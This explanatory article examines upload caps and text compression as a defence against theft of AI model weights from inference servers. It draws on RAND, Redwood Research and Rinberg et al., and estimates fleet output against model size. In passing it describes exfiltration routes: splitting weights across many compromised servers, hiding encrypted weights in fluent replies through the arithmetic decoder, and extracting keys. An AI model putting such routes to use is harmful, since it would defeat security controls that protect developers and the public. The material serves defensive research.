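# Inference servers restricted to narrow token-output interfaces

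## What an inference server sends out, and why its link can be capped

An inference server is a computer that runs a trained AI model and returns the model's answers to users. A large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes on the server, while a typical answer is a few kilobytes of text. Because of this difference in size, some security proposals would limit the server's outgoing connection to text, sent at a rate so low that a thief who had taken over the machine would need weeks or longer to copy the model.

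### Weights, tokens and one request

The large file contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Its size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, has seven billion weights of two bytes each, which come to about 14 GB, according to *AI — LLM Inference Service*, technical notes from the German physics laboratory GSI. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 TB. A 2024 RAND study of how AI companies can protect their weights put the storage needs of the most capable models in the terabytes.

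Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model while avoiding nearly all the cost of developing it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with the trained weights. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

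A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average. Inference means running the trained model on new input.

A user's program sends a prompt over the internet, along with a few settings such as the maximum length of the answer. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, a walkthrough of a popular open-source program for serving models, describes what happens on the server. One process accepts the request, converts the text into tokens and passes them to a second process, which schedules the work and runs the model on the graphics processors (GPUs). The second process sends the new tokens back to the first, which converts them into text and streams it to the user in small chunks.

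The work on the GPUs has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. vLLM's developers explain that this is possible because ordinary text inference has the complete prompt at the start. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling routine picks one, and the loop repeats with that token added to the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to ten times that of decode. The outgoing text comes from decode, the slower stage, which helps keep the outgoing stream small.

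The server receives a prompt and its settings and sends back the text of an answer, along with the data that network protocols add. It uses the weights to compute every token, but it doesn't need to send them anywhere to answer a request. Nor does it need to send the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save it from recomputing the prompt at each step.

### The minimum transfer time

Network engineers use the word egress for traffic that leaves a machine, a network zone or a building. To limit it, a provider draws a boundary around the machines that hold weights and counts every byte that crosses outward, whatever the byte is for. The output cap is a hard limit on that count in a given time. If W is the size of the weights and C is the output cap, then the time T that a thief needs to send the weights across the boundary obeys

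T ≥ W / C

The right-hand side is the minimum transfer time. A thief can make the theft harder to notice by encrypting the stolen bytes, hiding them inside ordinary answers or spreading them over many customer accounts, but none of these methods moves more bytes than C allows. The transfer can finish sooner only if W is smaller or some bytes cross the link uncounted.

If a server generates 20,000 tokens a second across all users, at 4 bytes a token, its legitimate output is 80 kB a second. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration, though 4 bytes is about what one would expect if an English word and its space take up five or six characters. With the link capped at exactly that rate, sending out a 1 TB model would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Over an uncapped link of 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, a second, it would take 20 seconds.

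The 145-day estimate is too long because a thief does not need an exact copy. Models still perform decently when their weights are reduced to 4 bits each, so RAND advises defenders to assume 4-bit weights whatever precision they use. If the terabyte in the example consists of 16-bit weights, the thief needs to move only 250 GB. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some parts of the network on each token. RAND suspects that a fraction of such a model, perhaps a quarter, could provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. At a tenth of the size, the theft from the single server would take about two weeks.

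An attacker who controls many servers can get the weights out faster. Each machine in a fleet usually serves the same model, so an attacker with 1,000 of them can have each one send a different thousandth of the weights. Each server stays within its cap of 80 kB a second, but together they send 80 MB a second, which is enough to send the whole terabyte in about three and a half hours.

| Outgoing rate | Full 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | A tenth of full size, 100 GB |
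|---|---|---|---|
| One server, uncapped (50 GB/s) | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One server, capped (80 kB/s) | 145 days | 36 days | 14 days |
| 1,000 servers, each capped (80 MB/s) | 3.5 hours | 52 minutes | 21 minutes |

A cap on each machine thus protects a large service only if a second cap limits the fleet as a whole. The second cap is harder to set because it depends on how much the servers actually send. If all 1,000 servers are busy all day, their legitimate output is 80 MB a second, and any lower limit cuts off users. If they are partly idle, or if most of their work is prefill, the cap can be lower. Rinberg and colleagues assume in one calculation that a service emits 1 TB of text a day, the output of about 145 of the illustrative servers at full load. Whether the idea works at all for a given model depends on the fleet's real output volume.

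To steal the weights in the minimum transfer time, a thief would have to use the entire cap, so no customer would receive an answer and the provider would notice at once. A thief who used only one percent of the cap would need a hundred times as long, or about two weeks instead of three and a half hours. For this reason, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats a limit as useful even where a fleet's total output exceeds the size of the weights. However, a thief who can hide data in answers that still look normal could use more of the cap without being noticed and finish sooner.

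### The attacker assumed

The proposals assume that the attacker already fully controls the host's software. In Rinberg and colleagues' threat model, the inference server is fully compromised and can alter any message before it goes out. An outside accomplice posing as a customer may choose the prompts and collect the replies. Redwood Research likewise asks what would still hold if an attacker "totally compromised" the inference servers.

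The record of ordinary software supports this planning assumption. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities that researchers reported over a decade, many of which would let a stranger take control of a system. It also cites an earlier RAND finding that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and its detection by an outsider. A well-resourced state can expect to hold several zero-days at a time.

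An attacker who controls the host also controls any firewall, log or rate limiter that runs on it, so the cap must sit in a device that the host cannot reconfigure. Encrypting the weights on disk does not help much, since an ordinary server has to decrypt them to compute with them. From inside the host, the attacker cannot change the size of the weight file or the bandwidth of a link that somebody else controls.

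A cap leaves other routes open. Someone could carry a storage device out of the building, and Redwood Research also mentions drilling through the walls. It therefore proposes searching staff at the exit, and counts it as a success if attackers have to resort to physical methods. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their threat model, along with side channels such as the timing of messages, which could leak data without adding to the bytes counted.

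An attacker can also use the model in place, without stealing the weights, to generate text that nobody monitors. Redwood Research judges this considerably less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. That judgment seems right if the provider discovers the misuse, because it can then switch the machines off, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy.

A cap on outgoing data also fails to protect small secrets. RAND observes that a model's architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and an encryption key is smaller still. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less guarded system and then needs to extract only the key, which would pass under any workable cap almost instantly. The cap protects only the copies inside the boundary, so it does little good if less guarded copies exist elsewhere.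 It also does not prevent distillation, in which an outsider buys large numbers of answers and trains an imitation on them without ever accessing the weights.

### How slow is slow enough

Whether a minimum transfer time is long enough depends on what happens before the transfer finishes. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. Fast theft finishes before people can react, for example when 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. Intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team a chance to detect it and intervene. Slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value.

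The uncapped server and the fleet with only per-machine caps fall into the first class. The single capped server falls into the second or third, depending on how far the thief can shrink the weights. A cap moves a theft from the first class toward the third. In the second class it only delays the theft, which is useful only if someone is watching for it.

The boundary of the third class also depends on who wants the model. A commercial rival may have no interest in a year-old model, but a group that wants help with a weapon might find it good enough. For a model that could give such help, a defender would want a minimum transfer time of many years.

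RAND's figures are at that cautious end. For its third of five security levels, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND suggested that production inference accept only text and return only tokens or logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities). It also suggested that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights do so where total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size a year. For the fourth level, meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, it called for hardware limits on every continuous outgoing connection that together allow no more than, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size a year.

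At a limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year, transferring the whole model would take at least 20 years, or two years if the copy were shrunk tenfold. For a 1 TB model, the limit is 50 GB a year, or about 400 tokens a second. The illustrative server emits about 50 times as much. RAND offers the threshold as an example and says that setting it properly needs more research.

Limits on individual setups also add up across a fleet. RAND applies the limit to a "protected setup", which may be a single device or a whole data center, and allows several setups, each with a copy of the weights. If 1,000 single-device setups each had their own 5 percent, together they could emit one full copy a week. RAND's plan for researchers avoids this by limiting the number of accounts as well as the quota. At 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts would need 20 months to move a terabyte.

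The experts RAND interviewed, who included security staff from AI companies and government specialists, disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly disturb legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and could not be imposed without severely harming the service. Judging whether they would cause that harm requires knowing how much text a fleet has to emit relative to the size of the model it serves. Redwood Research named this ratio as the main uncertainty in its own proposal, and noted that AI companies held most of the information needed to estimate it.

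## The 2024 upload-limit proposal and the compression experiments that followed

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2024 proposal for Redwood Research, thought that all the data an AI company's best model sends out over its working life might be too small to hold a stolen copy of its weights. He expected the number of tokens a model generates to be roughly comparable to the number of its weights, and he expected providers to be able to compress those tokens to a small fraction of their size. Later experiments have mostly tested the compression.

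### Two data centers and a shared model

The proposal splits the service between two data centers. The inner one holds the strong model that the company wants to protect and has a capped outgoing link. The outer one deals with users and has no copy of the strong model. Both hold a second, weaker model, either an open-source one or one whose theft would do little harm. To protect GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, Greenblatt suggested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the weaker model. A request then goes through four steps:

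1. The outer data center receives a prompt, gives it an identification number and sends both inward. If the answer involves random sampling, it also sends a seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices.
2. The strong model generates the answer.
3. The inner data center uses the weak model to compress the answer and sends the result out with the identification number. It does not return the prompt or the seed, because the outer data center already has them.
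4. The outer data center uses its own copy of the weak model to restore the exact text and passes it to the user.

Users expect text to appear as the model generates it, so the inner data center can't wait until each answer is complete. Greenblatt proposed sending a message about every ten tokens, with each message combining the latest text for perhaps 128 users. At 0.1 bit per token, the compression he hoped for, each message carries about 128 bits of text, plus 8 or 16 bits for a number identifying the whole batch. He assumed a protocol written from scratch because a standard TCP/IP header is at least 320 bits.

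Some text doesn't need to cross the boundary. A service that generates several candidate answers can choose one inside and send only that one. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside unless a monitoring system flags it for review. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate data center next door, with its own limit on what leaves.

Redwood Research also proposed reordering the model's neurons at regular intervals. A reordered model produces the same outputs, but pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. A thief who copies the weights gradually would have to undo each reordering without attracting attention, or send more data over the link.

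### Arithmetic coding

The compression method in step 3 is arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the weak model predicts the first token of the answer with probabilities of 0.80 for "Paris", 0.15 for "The" and 0.05 for "Lyon". The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices of those widths, so "Paris" gets 0 to 0.80, "The" gets 0.80 to 0.95, and "Lyon" gets 0.95 to 1.

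If the strong model produced "Paris", the encoder keeps only that slice and divides it again according to the weak model's prediction for the next token. If the weak model gives the end-of-answer marker a probability of 0.90 after either city, the complete answer "Paris" corresponds to the range from 0 to 0.72.

The encoder now finds the shortest string of bits whose range fits inside this one. The single bit 0 stands for every number from 0 to 0.5, so one bit is enough. The complete answer "Lyon" corresponds to a much narrower range, from 0.95 to 0.995, and needs six bits, 111101.

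The outer data center decodes the message by repeating the same divisions with its own copy of the weak model. The range from 0 to 0.5 lies inside the slice for "Paris", so the first token is "Paris". The data center then adds that token to the prompt, runs the weak model again and finds the end marker. Any model that predicts text token by token can supply the probabilities. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025), for example, describes using a weighted combination of models.

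The length of the code, apart from a little rounding at the end, is

bits ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit. To reach 0.1 bit per token, the weak model must typically give about 93 percent to the token that the strong model actually chose.

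The expected number of bits needed to encode each token is H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where P is the strong model's distribution and Q the weak model's. The entropy H(P) measures how random the strong model's choices are, and the divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far the weak model's predictions are from the strong model's. Greenblatt would reduce the divergence by training the weak model to imitate the strong one and training the strong one to give short answers that the weak one predicts well. The shared seed is meant to handle the randomness by giving both data centers the same random draws, but he did not settle on an exact scheme.

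### Output over a model's lifetime

Greenblatt's estimate of total output starts from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Under these laws, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. He reasoned that a company's best model would probably not process more than ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps notably fewer, because a company with that much demand would do better to spend more on training. Many of the tokens processed in use are prompts, which don't need to leave the server.

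Output is close to the model in size only with strong compression. A model that generates as many tokens as it read in training produces 20 tokens per weight. These take up 40 times as much space as a 16-bit weight at 4 bytes per token, but only an eighth as much at 0.1 bit per token. If the model generates a hundred times as many tokens as it read in training, the output is about 12 times the size of the model even at 0.1 bit per token, with no allowance for prompts.

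The reasoning doesn't apply to small, cheap models, which companies train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends and then run at very high volume. In the forum discussion of the proposal, someone replying on behalf of Redwood Research called comparable scale "a core assumption" of the method for a company's most capable model.

Greenblatt worked through an example for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4 took up 1 TB in compressed form and that each new generation would have ten times as many weights, so GPT-6 would take up 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He then imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At 0.1 bit per token, the books would take up 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights, and as ordinary text they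 would be about 32 times the size of the weights.

The model in this example is probably too large. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by Roy Rinberg, lead author on the 2025 study of weight theft discussed above, assumes a 1 TB model and a company that emits 1 TB of text a day. A reader suggested 1 to 10 TB for the model and 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data center, and Rinberg largely agreed. By these figures, a service emits about a model's worth of text every day or every few days.

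Greenblatt's compression target would still make a large difference. Rinberg counts 2 bytes per token, so his terabyte a day is 500 billion tokens, or about 90 trillion in six months. At 0.1 bit per token, those tokens would take up 1.1 TB, about the size of the model, compared with 11 TB at 1 bit per token.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that the scheme could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to break the data center's physical security to get the weights. He estimated about a 60 percent chance that serious work on compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defense even without a strong guarantee. He noted that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

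### Measured compression

Redwood Research published one small test with the proposal. Fabien Roger fine-tuned a model from the open Pythia family on answers from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and then fine-tuned a smaller Pythia model to imitate it. He measured how well the smaller model predicted new answers from the larger one, which gives the number of bits arithmetic coding would need to encode them.

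The result was below 1 bit per token. It fell as both models grew while the gap between them stayed fixed, but Greenblatt thought size alone was unlikely to bring it below 0.1. The test conditions were also favorable, because the large model always chose its most probable token and so left no randomness for the small model to predict.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to compress text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between users and chatbots. Mistral alone achieved a compression ratio of 0.18. The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that specializes a model, for each of ten topics. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09.

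A service would have to pick the adapter for each answer. Rinberg and colleagues built a program that chooses from the prompt alone, which both data centers have. It picked the right topic just 55 percent of the time, but the ratio rose only to 0.10 because adapters for other topics also help. On WildChat, another collection of chats, the right adapter reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10. On Wikipedia text it reduced the ratio much less, from 0.176 to 0.148, so the gain depends on what users ask for.

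These ratios take the original size to be about 15 bits per token, which is enough to give each of Mistral's 32,000 possible tokens its own number. A ratio of 0.09 therefore means about 1.4 bits per token, which is more than in the Pythia test and about 14 times Greenblatt's target. Neither experiment trained the strong model to produce output that is easier to compress, which Greenblatt considered one of the most promising ways to reach his target.

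An answer can also be reworded and remain useful. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. After arithmetic coding, the compression ratio relative to the original length was 0.073 for the original solutions and 0.039 for the rewrites. Generating ten rewrites and keeping the most compressible one lowered the ratio to 0.034.

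The rewrites were about four times shorter but saved only about half the bits. Rewriting removes stock phrases such as "Therefore", which take almost no bits to send because the weak model predicts them easily. The remaining text is harder to predict and takes more bits per character.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sends ten bits per answer, whatever the answer's length. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, first attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items. Opus answers each question with one bit, and Haiku then revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the server's boundary, because an identical copy of Haiku inside the server can generate the same ones.

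Ten bits is 0.06 to 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer from Opus. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on problems that Haiku had failed and at least one larger model, usually Opus, had solved. After revising its solutions, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems in the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent in the harder ones.

However, Haiku also gets a second try at each problem, which could help even if Opus contributed nothing. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the same procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so nothing crossed the link.

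| Benchmark | Problems | Corrected with Haiku's own answers | Corrected with Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
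| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the second try. Across all 557 problems, Haiku corrected about 19 percent with its own answers and 21 percent with answers from Opus, a difference of about 11 problems. Answers from Opus clearly helped in geometry and helped a little on GSM8K, but Haiku did better without them on AIME. The highest reported figure, 72 percent, comes from a set of twelve problems.

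Even this small advantage may be overstated. According to the paper's main text, Opus could see the correct answer when it answered the questions, but according to an appendix, it worked from its own solution. In a variant that definitely withheld the correct answer and let a judge model end the exchange early, Haiku corrected 22.0 percent with Opus's answers and 21.9 percent with its own. With a different kind of judge, the figures were 22.6 and 20.8 percent. These averages also include problems that all the models had failed.

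Yes-or-no questions are also a poor use of ten bits on some of these problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to send the answer itself. Haiku could then write an explanation for it, although the explanation might be wrong.

Better questions might help more than more questions would. Raising the number of questions to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. When Opus also generated the questions, the share of corrected programs in MBPP rose from 38 to 52 percent. But the outer data center can't run Opus, so Opus's questions would have to cross the link as text, and the message would no longer be ten bits.

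### What each method buys

If a server holds a 1 TB model and outputs 1 TB of text a day, its daily upload cap must be at least the compressed size of that text. The table shows how long a thief would need at that minimum cap to extract the full model or a copy a tenth of the size. RAND advised defenders to assume the thief has the smaller copy.

| Method | Ratio | Daily output | Full 1 TB | 100 GB copy |
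|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| With the right adapter | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Brief rewriting, mathematics only | 0.034–0.039 | 34–39 GB | 26–29 days | 2.6–2.9 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 0.0006–0.004 | 0.6–4 GB | 250 days to 4.6 years | 25 days to 5.5 months |

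Lossless compression increases the time needed to steal a full copy of the model from one day to more than a week, which gives an incident-response team time to act. Stealing a shrunken copy would still take only about a day. Neither result comes close to the limit RAND suggested for its fourth security level, which is 5 percent of the model's size per year. Even with adapters, the service would emit about 33 times the model's size each year.

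The last row is hypothetical. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg writes that the yes-or-no method isn't ready for production, because it works only on some answers. He and his colleagues propose trying it first and falling back on rewriting or lossless compression when it fails. The fallback would then account for most of the traffic. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest used adapters, a full copy would take 22 days. To reach 250 days, the method would have to work on about 97 percent of answers.

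In practice, a cap also has to allow for busy periods. Rinberg suggests a limiter that permits short bursts but enforces a fixed daily total, so that peaks in demand don't increase how much a thief can take in 24 hours.

Rinberg also considers a smaller secret, the private 100 MB adapter of a team that runs a public model and sends out 1 GB of text a day. A thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours without compression, or in a day at a compression ratio of 0.1.

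All these times assume that the thief uses the entire link. A thief who hides data in normal-looking answers can use only part of the link, but a commenter on the forum version of Redwood Research's proposal pointed out that a small share is enough over many conversations. At 128 bytes in each of a billion sessions a month, a 640 GB model would leak in about five months.

The compression scheme also makes it easier to hide data. An arithmetic decoder turns any string of bits into text, and random-looking bits into text that is likely under the weak model. If a thief sent encrypted weights in place of compressed answers, users would receive fluent replies of roughly the weak model's quality. An accomplice with the same weak model and the prompts could convert the replies back into bits. The provider would therefore have to watch for a drop in quality, which is harder to notice than nonsense.

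### Computing, delay and altered answers

Lossless compression leaves the answers unchanged but requires a second fleet of machines. The inner data center can compress a finished answer in one parallel pass, as in prefill, but the outer one has to run the weak model once for each token it restores, as in decode. At Rinberg's volume, the outer data center would have to restore almost 6 million tokens a second.

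*The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) found that, after other inefficiencies were removed, running the model took up most of the decompression time and coding very little, so faster coding software would not save much time. Predicting several tokens at once reduces the number of model runs but makes the compressed text longer.

The two copies of the weak model must also produce exactly the same probabilities. Different hardware, or a different mix of requests in a batch, can change the last digits of a calculation. If this shifts the edge of a slice past the encoded number, the decoder gets that token and everything after it wrong. Many earlier studies missed the problem because they compressed and decompressed on the same machine.

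Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code after each short block, which they estimate adds about 0.125 bit per token. This is small compared with the 1.4 bits they achieved but more than Greenblatt's entire target. They still consider reliable coding across different machines an open problem.

The yes-or-no method fails in a similar way if the inner copy of Haiku generates different questions from the outer one. One solution is to send the outer copy's questions inward, where the link has no cap. Another is to compress the questions and send them out with the answers. In a test on 90 such exchanges, the second approach took about 720 bits per exchange instead of ten, roughly half of what adapters would need for a full answer of a thousand tokens.

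Rewriting and yes-or-no questions also make users wait, because the strong model has to finish a solution before the brief version or the corrections can follow. Users then receive a different text from the one the strong model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible of several answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but they did not test whether the answers were still clear or complete. They tested the yes-or-no method only on problems whose answers a program can check, not on advice, summaries or creative writing.

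Revision can also spoil a correct answer. On six of the benchmarks, the yes-or-no procedure with Opus turned between 0 and 11 percent of Haiku's correct answers into wrong ones. On AIME the figure was 69 percent, but Haiku also failed 59 percent of those problems when it simply tried them again. A user would not know that an answer had been replaced, and Rinberg's post concludes that a lossy system must at least make its errors detectable.

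### Nested tiers of models

Rinberg and colleagues extend the design from two data centers to a series of tiers, with the most capable model in the center behind the strictest limit. Each tier passes its answers to a less capable model in the next tier out, which has a higher limit. The outermost model writes the text that users read.

A company could in theory build this today with lossless compression. Every tier would carry the same text, but the outer tiers would need more bits because their weaker models predict the text less well. With yes-or-no questions, each tier could change the meaning of what it passes on, and Rinberg finds it hard to predict how the errors would add up.

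Tiered limits make sense only if more capable models are also more dangerous to lose. If every model above a certain capability level is equally dangerous to lose, the company has to put the strictest limit on all of them, and the tiers may add no protection.

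## How much text commercial fleets emit compared with the size of a model

By 2026, the products of a company like Google send out enough text in a few hours to equal the size of a frontier model. One large data center would probably take about a day, and a deployment that serves a single business customer might take years. These are estimates, because output in bytes has to be inferred from the number of tokens that AI companies say their models process, which includes prompts.

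### Tokens processed per day

Google has published the most data on this. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the total for all its products at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day, up from about 480 trillion a month a year earlier. The total includes the AI summaries in Google Search, which reach 2.5 billion people a month. Developers and businesses using Google's APIs accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the total.

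The API figure has since risen to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or 46 trillion a day, according to an October 28 statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). That is more than four times the volume a year earlier. If Google's other products have grown as fast as the API since May, the company now processes about 177 trillion tokens a day.

OpenAI's figures are older. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Unlike the later statistics, his number counts only the models' output. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day by October 2025, but this includes prompts and leaves out ChatGPT. If the API's volume had then grown fourfold in a year, as Google's did, it would have reached about 34 trillion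 tokens a day in October 2026.

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single interface. It handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), an announcement by one of OpenRouter's investors, gives a rate of about 1.5 quadrillion a year in May 2026, or 4.1 trillion a day. The providers' machines hold the weights and generate the text, so adding OpenRouter's volume to the other companies' counts would probably count some tokens twice. OpenRouter's data is more useful as a sample of how people use models.

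### From tokens processed to text sent

Most of these tokens are input. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* used OpenRouter's numbers to estimate that models generate about 10 percent of the tokens they process. Rinberg's calculation in the post assumed about half, though he expected the true share to be lower. He also added up the usage of about 20 colleagues in AI safety. Their API calls and coding agents produced 5 GB of output a week and took in about 20 times as much, so output was just under 5 percent of the total.

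Neither estimate measures a large company's traffic, but the growing use of agents makes a low share of output tokens plausible. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 20 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a software tool returns another 500. Because the model receives the whole transcript again at every step, it reads 390,000 tokens and writes 10,000, so output is 2.5 percent of the total. Aubakirova and Midha found that prompts on OpenRouter were getting longer and sessions had more turns. Ordinary chat raises the output share because a short question often gets a long answer. A range of 5 to 10 percent seems reasonable for a mixture of the two.

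Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text that many providers hide from the user or summarize. This text uses none of the output budget if it stays inside the boundary. Companies generally bill it as output, so the 5 to 10 percent probably includes it, but the published totals do not list it separately. If half of all generated tokens were hidden reasoning, the visible text would be half of what the table below gives. The table does not subtract hidden reasoning because there is too little evidence to estimate its share, so its figures for visible text are on the high side.

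The table converts tokens to bytes at 4 bytes per token, as in the earlier single-server example. Rinberg and the commenter use 2 bytes, which is about right if the server sends each token's number in the vocabulary and a machine outside turns the numbers into text. Using 2 bytes would halve every result. Neither figure includes protocol overhead, images or audio.

| Source of the text | Tokens processed a day | Text generated a day |
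|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | not given | 0.5–0.6 TB |
| Google, all products, July 2025 | 33 trillion | 7–13 TB |
| OpenAI, API only, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7–3.4 TB |
| OpenRouter, May 2026 | 4.1 trillion | 0.8–1.6 TB |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 21–42 TB |
| Google, API only, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 9–18 TB |
| Google, all products, October 2026 (extrapolated) | 177 trillion | 35–71 TB |
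| OpenAI, API only, October 2026 (extrapolated) | 34 trillion | 7–14 TB |

More than a billion people use OpenAI's products each week, according to *10 億人超の ChatGPT ユーザーを支えるオンラインストレージの急速な拡張*, a post by Lee and Yu (2026) on the company's storage system. If each of a billion users received 500 words a day from ChatGPT, which is a guess, that would add nearly 3 TB to OpenAI's daily output, bringing the total to between 10 and 17 TB.

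Rinberg's figure of 1 TB a day for OpenAI therefore looks too low for late 2026, though it was close when he made it. He took OpenRouter's volume in November 2025 and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much. OpenAI's API alone was processing more than eight times OpenRouter's volume. But he also assumed that half the tokens were output, which is probably several times too many, so the two errors partly cancel.

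### Published model sizes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how many weights their leading models have. The same commenter on Rinberg's post notes that Elon Musk has given figures for his company xAI's models: 3 trillion weights each for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and 6 trillion for the upcoming Grok 5. Companies often run models at 4 to 8 bits per weight. At that precision, Grok 3 and Grok 4 would each take up 1.5 to 3 TB, and Grok 5 would take up 3 to 6 TB.

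The commenter also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as discussing how to secure "multi-terabyte model weights". The phrase rules out a model of a few hundred gigabytes but gives no upper limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a model similar to GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. OpenAI did not disclose these figures.

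The calculations below use a model size of 3 TB, which is in the middle of these figures. Model size has grown much more slowly than output. Google's token count rose nearly sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026, while Musk's figures for Grok's size only double with each generation.

### Server, data center, company and model

The commenter puts both a data center's daily text output and a model's size at 1 to 10 TB. With those ranges, the minimum time to transfer a model is between 2.4 hours and ten days.

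The upper end of the estimated output range, 1 to 10 TB a day per data center, depended on an extrapolation that turned out to be wrong. The commenter started from Google's quadrillion tokens in July 2025, which at 10 percent output and 2 bytes per token gives about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each of ten data centers. Google's volume had just doubled in two months, and at that rate it would have grown sixteenfold by March 2026, to about 11 TB a day per data center. Google's actual total in May 2026 was only 3.2 times the July figure, which gives about 2 TB a day per data center, or 4 TB at 4 bytes per token. The estimated range still holds, but the likely value is in its lower half.

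The number of data centers is a weaker assumption. Ten is the commenter's guess, and companies do not say how many of their sites hold a given model. Lee and Yu write that OpenAI's storage system runs in about 40 regions, but a region that stores conversations may not hold any weights. With 40 equally busy sites instead of ten, each would send out a quarter as much text. Each site could then have a lower cap, but this would help only against an attacker confined to one site.

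A company's traffic is also split among many models, and only some of them are worth protecting with a cap. The split can be uneven. In one week of early 2026, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter processed about 8.7 trillion tokens, according to a tally relayed by Aigazine. MiniMax M2.5 accounted for 2.45 trillion, Kimi K2.5 for 1.21 trillion and GLM 5 for 881 billion. If a company's best model similarly handles a quarter of its tokens and runs on separate machines, the boundary around those machines needs to let out only a quarter of the company's text.

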